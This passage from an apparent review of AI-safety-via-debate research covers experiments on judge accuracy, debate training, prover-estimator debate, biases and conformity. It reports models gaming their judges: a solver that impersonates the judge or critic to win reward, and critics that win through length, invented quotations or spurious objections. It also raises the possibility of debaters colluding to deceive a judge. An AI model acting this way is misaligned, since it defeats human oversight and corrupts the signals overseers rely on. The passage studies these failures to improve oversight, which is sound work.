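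The title also overstates the contrast with AI judges. The table shows the accuracy of five models before and after they read debates. For the last column, prompts gave half of the judges a true general belief about the topic and half a false one.

| Judge | No assigned belief (%) | Assigned beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 52.3 → 50.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 51.5 → 52.5 |
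| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 53.8 → 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |

Without assigned beliefs, the models already knew most of the answers and had far less to gain than people did. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro started near 50%, as people did, they improved by 7 and 10 points, both statistically significant gains. It is unclear how closely a belief assigned by a prompt resembles a real one, since a model may keep defending it simply because it was told to. Small models did worse, and Gemma-3-4B, with no assigned belief, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

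Other results on judges are more favorable to debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), debate beat consultancy for all five types of judge, and model judges with human personas reached 78.5% accuracy. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that judges did better as their general ability rose, while the debaters' success stayed about constant. However, Elasky and colleagues note that in the same paper, every oversight method tested succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

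### Training debaters to win

All of these experiments except the digit game used people or prompted models as debaters, but the original proposal was to train models through debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges answered reading questions more accurately when the debaters had trained to win. Training consultants to persuade judges did not improve their accuracy.

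Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to improve a model's own answers. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model played both a solver and a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The judge gave eight verdicts, and if six favored the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the baseline, the judge evaluated the solver without a critic.

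Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a behavior called reward hacking. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, this behavior didn't appear, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

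Part of the stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had changed less after the same number of steps. A baseline that learned equally slowly would show how much of the stability comes from the critic.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations. With this judge, letting the solver reply to the critic improved both the judge's verdicts and the solver's accuracy, unlike the replies in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, which used untrained debaters.

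Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate training made the solver more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. The model could already solve most of the maths problems at the start, so the researchers restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even a perfect judge can't help if the honest debater can't find the false claim. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the square root, into 1,000 ranges and makes a separate claim for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but finding it means factoring the number, which neither debater can do. The opponent may know from a quick test that the number isn't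 prime and still be unable to say which range contains the factor. If it picks a range at random, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the false claim.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes cross-examination, an earlier idea for catching dishonest debaters. A debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate and ask it whether a particular statement is true. This exposes a debater that changes its story, but it doesn't solve the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater doesn't know which of its own claims is false.

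Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the opponent has to do:

1. The prover breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true, without having to name a false one.
3. The prover picks one claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim in the same way.

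In the example, the estimator can give every range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't point to a range where that estimate is clearly wrong. But if 1,000 claims each have a 0.1% chance of being false, one will be false on average, so together they don't support the conclusion that the number is prime.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent. The proof assumes that the answer is stable, meaning that tiny errors in the probabilities don't change it. The result is about idealized debaters and leaves open whether language models can estimate so many small probabilities well, and whether important real questions are stable in this sense.

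### Persuasive falsehoods, biased judges and shared errors

A debater can also win with a bad argument that sounds good. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, using jargon, fallacies, extra length or repeated emphasis on early information. They did this for both true and false accusations, and it moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

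This is good evidence that rhetoric can sway human judges even when an opponent is present. The size of the effect is less certain, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also had no consultancy arm, so the experiment can't show whether the same rhetoric would have moved people further without an opponent.

In experiments by Khan and colleagues, more persuasive debaters helped judges because persuasion helped the honest side more. Defenders of debate can cite this result, but it came from debates with genuine quotes, and results from training are less encouraging. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the correct answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, the critic improved only slowly. The same model learned to recognize right and wrong solutions accurately, so the difficulty was in persuading the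 judge.

Judges may have biases that the debaters did not cause. In the detective debates, people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each of the four stories always used the same order, so the two in which that side spoke first may have been easier. Researchers can present each debate in both orders and limit its length, as Khan and colleagues did for model judges. They can also direct judges to the evidence. Among people who explained their verdict, those who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the rest 46%, though those who cited it may already have been better at detective stories.

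Debaters can also share an error, especially when they are copies of one model. If both believe the same falsehood, the one assigned to attack it may not know the right objection. Results from Elasky and colleagues partly address this problem, because their debaters solved only 60–74% of the problems but judged 76–91% of proposed solutions correctly. A copy can therefore catch some errors that it would have made itself, but it can't supply knowledge that both copies lack. Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater that admits ignorance and can show why the question is too hard to answer, which would at least keep the judge from reaching a confident verdict when neither debater knows the answer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* adds the concern that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

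### What conformity between peers implies for opposed debaters

Experiments on conformity show that agents often adopt a peer's answer, even after reading a faulty argument for it. Debaters assigned fixed, opposite answers can't do this, so they can't end up agreeing on a wrong answer. Peer debate also makes agents' answers less independent, which weakens a vote taken afterward, but this doesn't directly affect debate before a judge because nobody counts the debaters' votes. An opponent may therefore still help a judge, even though peer debate has a poor record against budget-matched voting. Success with a judge also doesn't show that peers improve one another's answers.

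Conformity can still enter a judged debate in other ways. A critic who is free to agree may endorse a wrong solution, and Elasky and colleagues found that over-endorsement was the most common critic error. Requiring the critic to disagree prevents this but also makes it attack right answers. The judge may also follow whichever argument sounds better, much as an agent in a peer debate follows a persuasive peer.

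When a debate has several judges, they can also debate one another. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate they had read. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Minority judges abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones (25.8% and 17.7%). In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, minority judges instead abandoned wrong answers more often (27.8%, compared with 11.1% for right answers), and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Discussion did not improve the accuracy of human judges, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.
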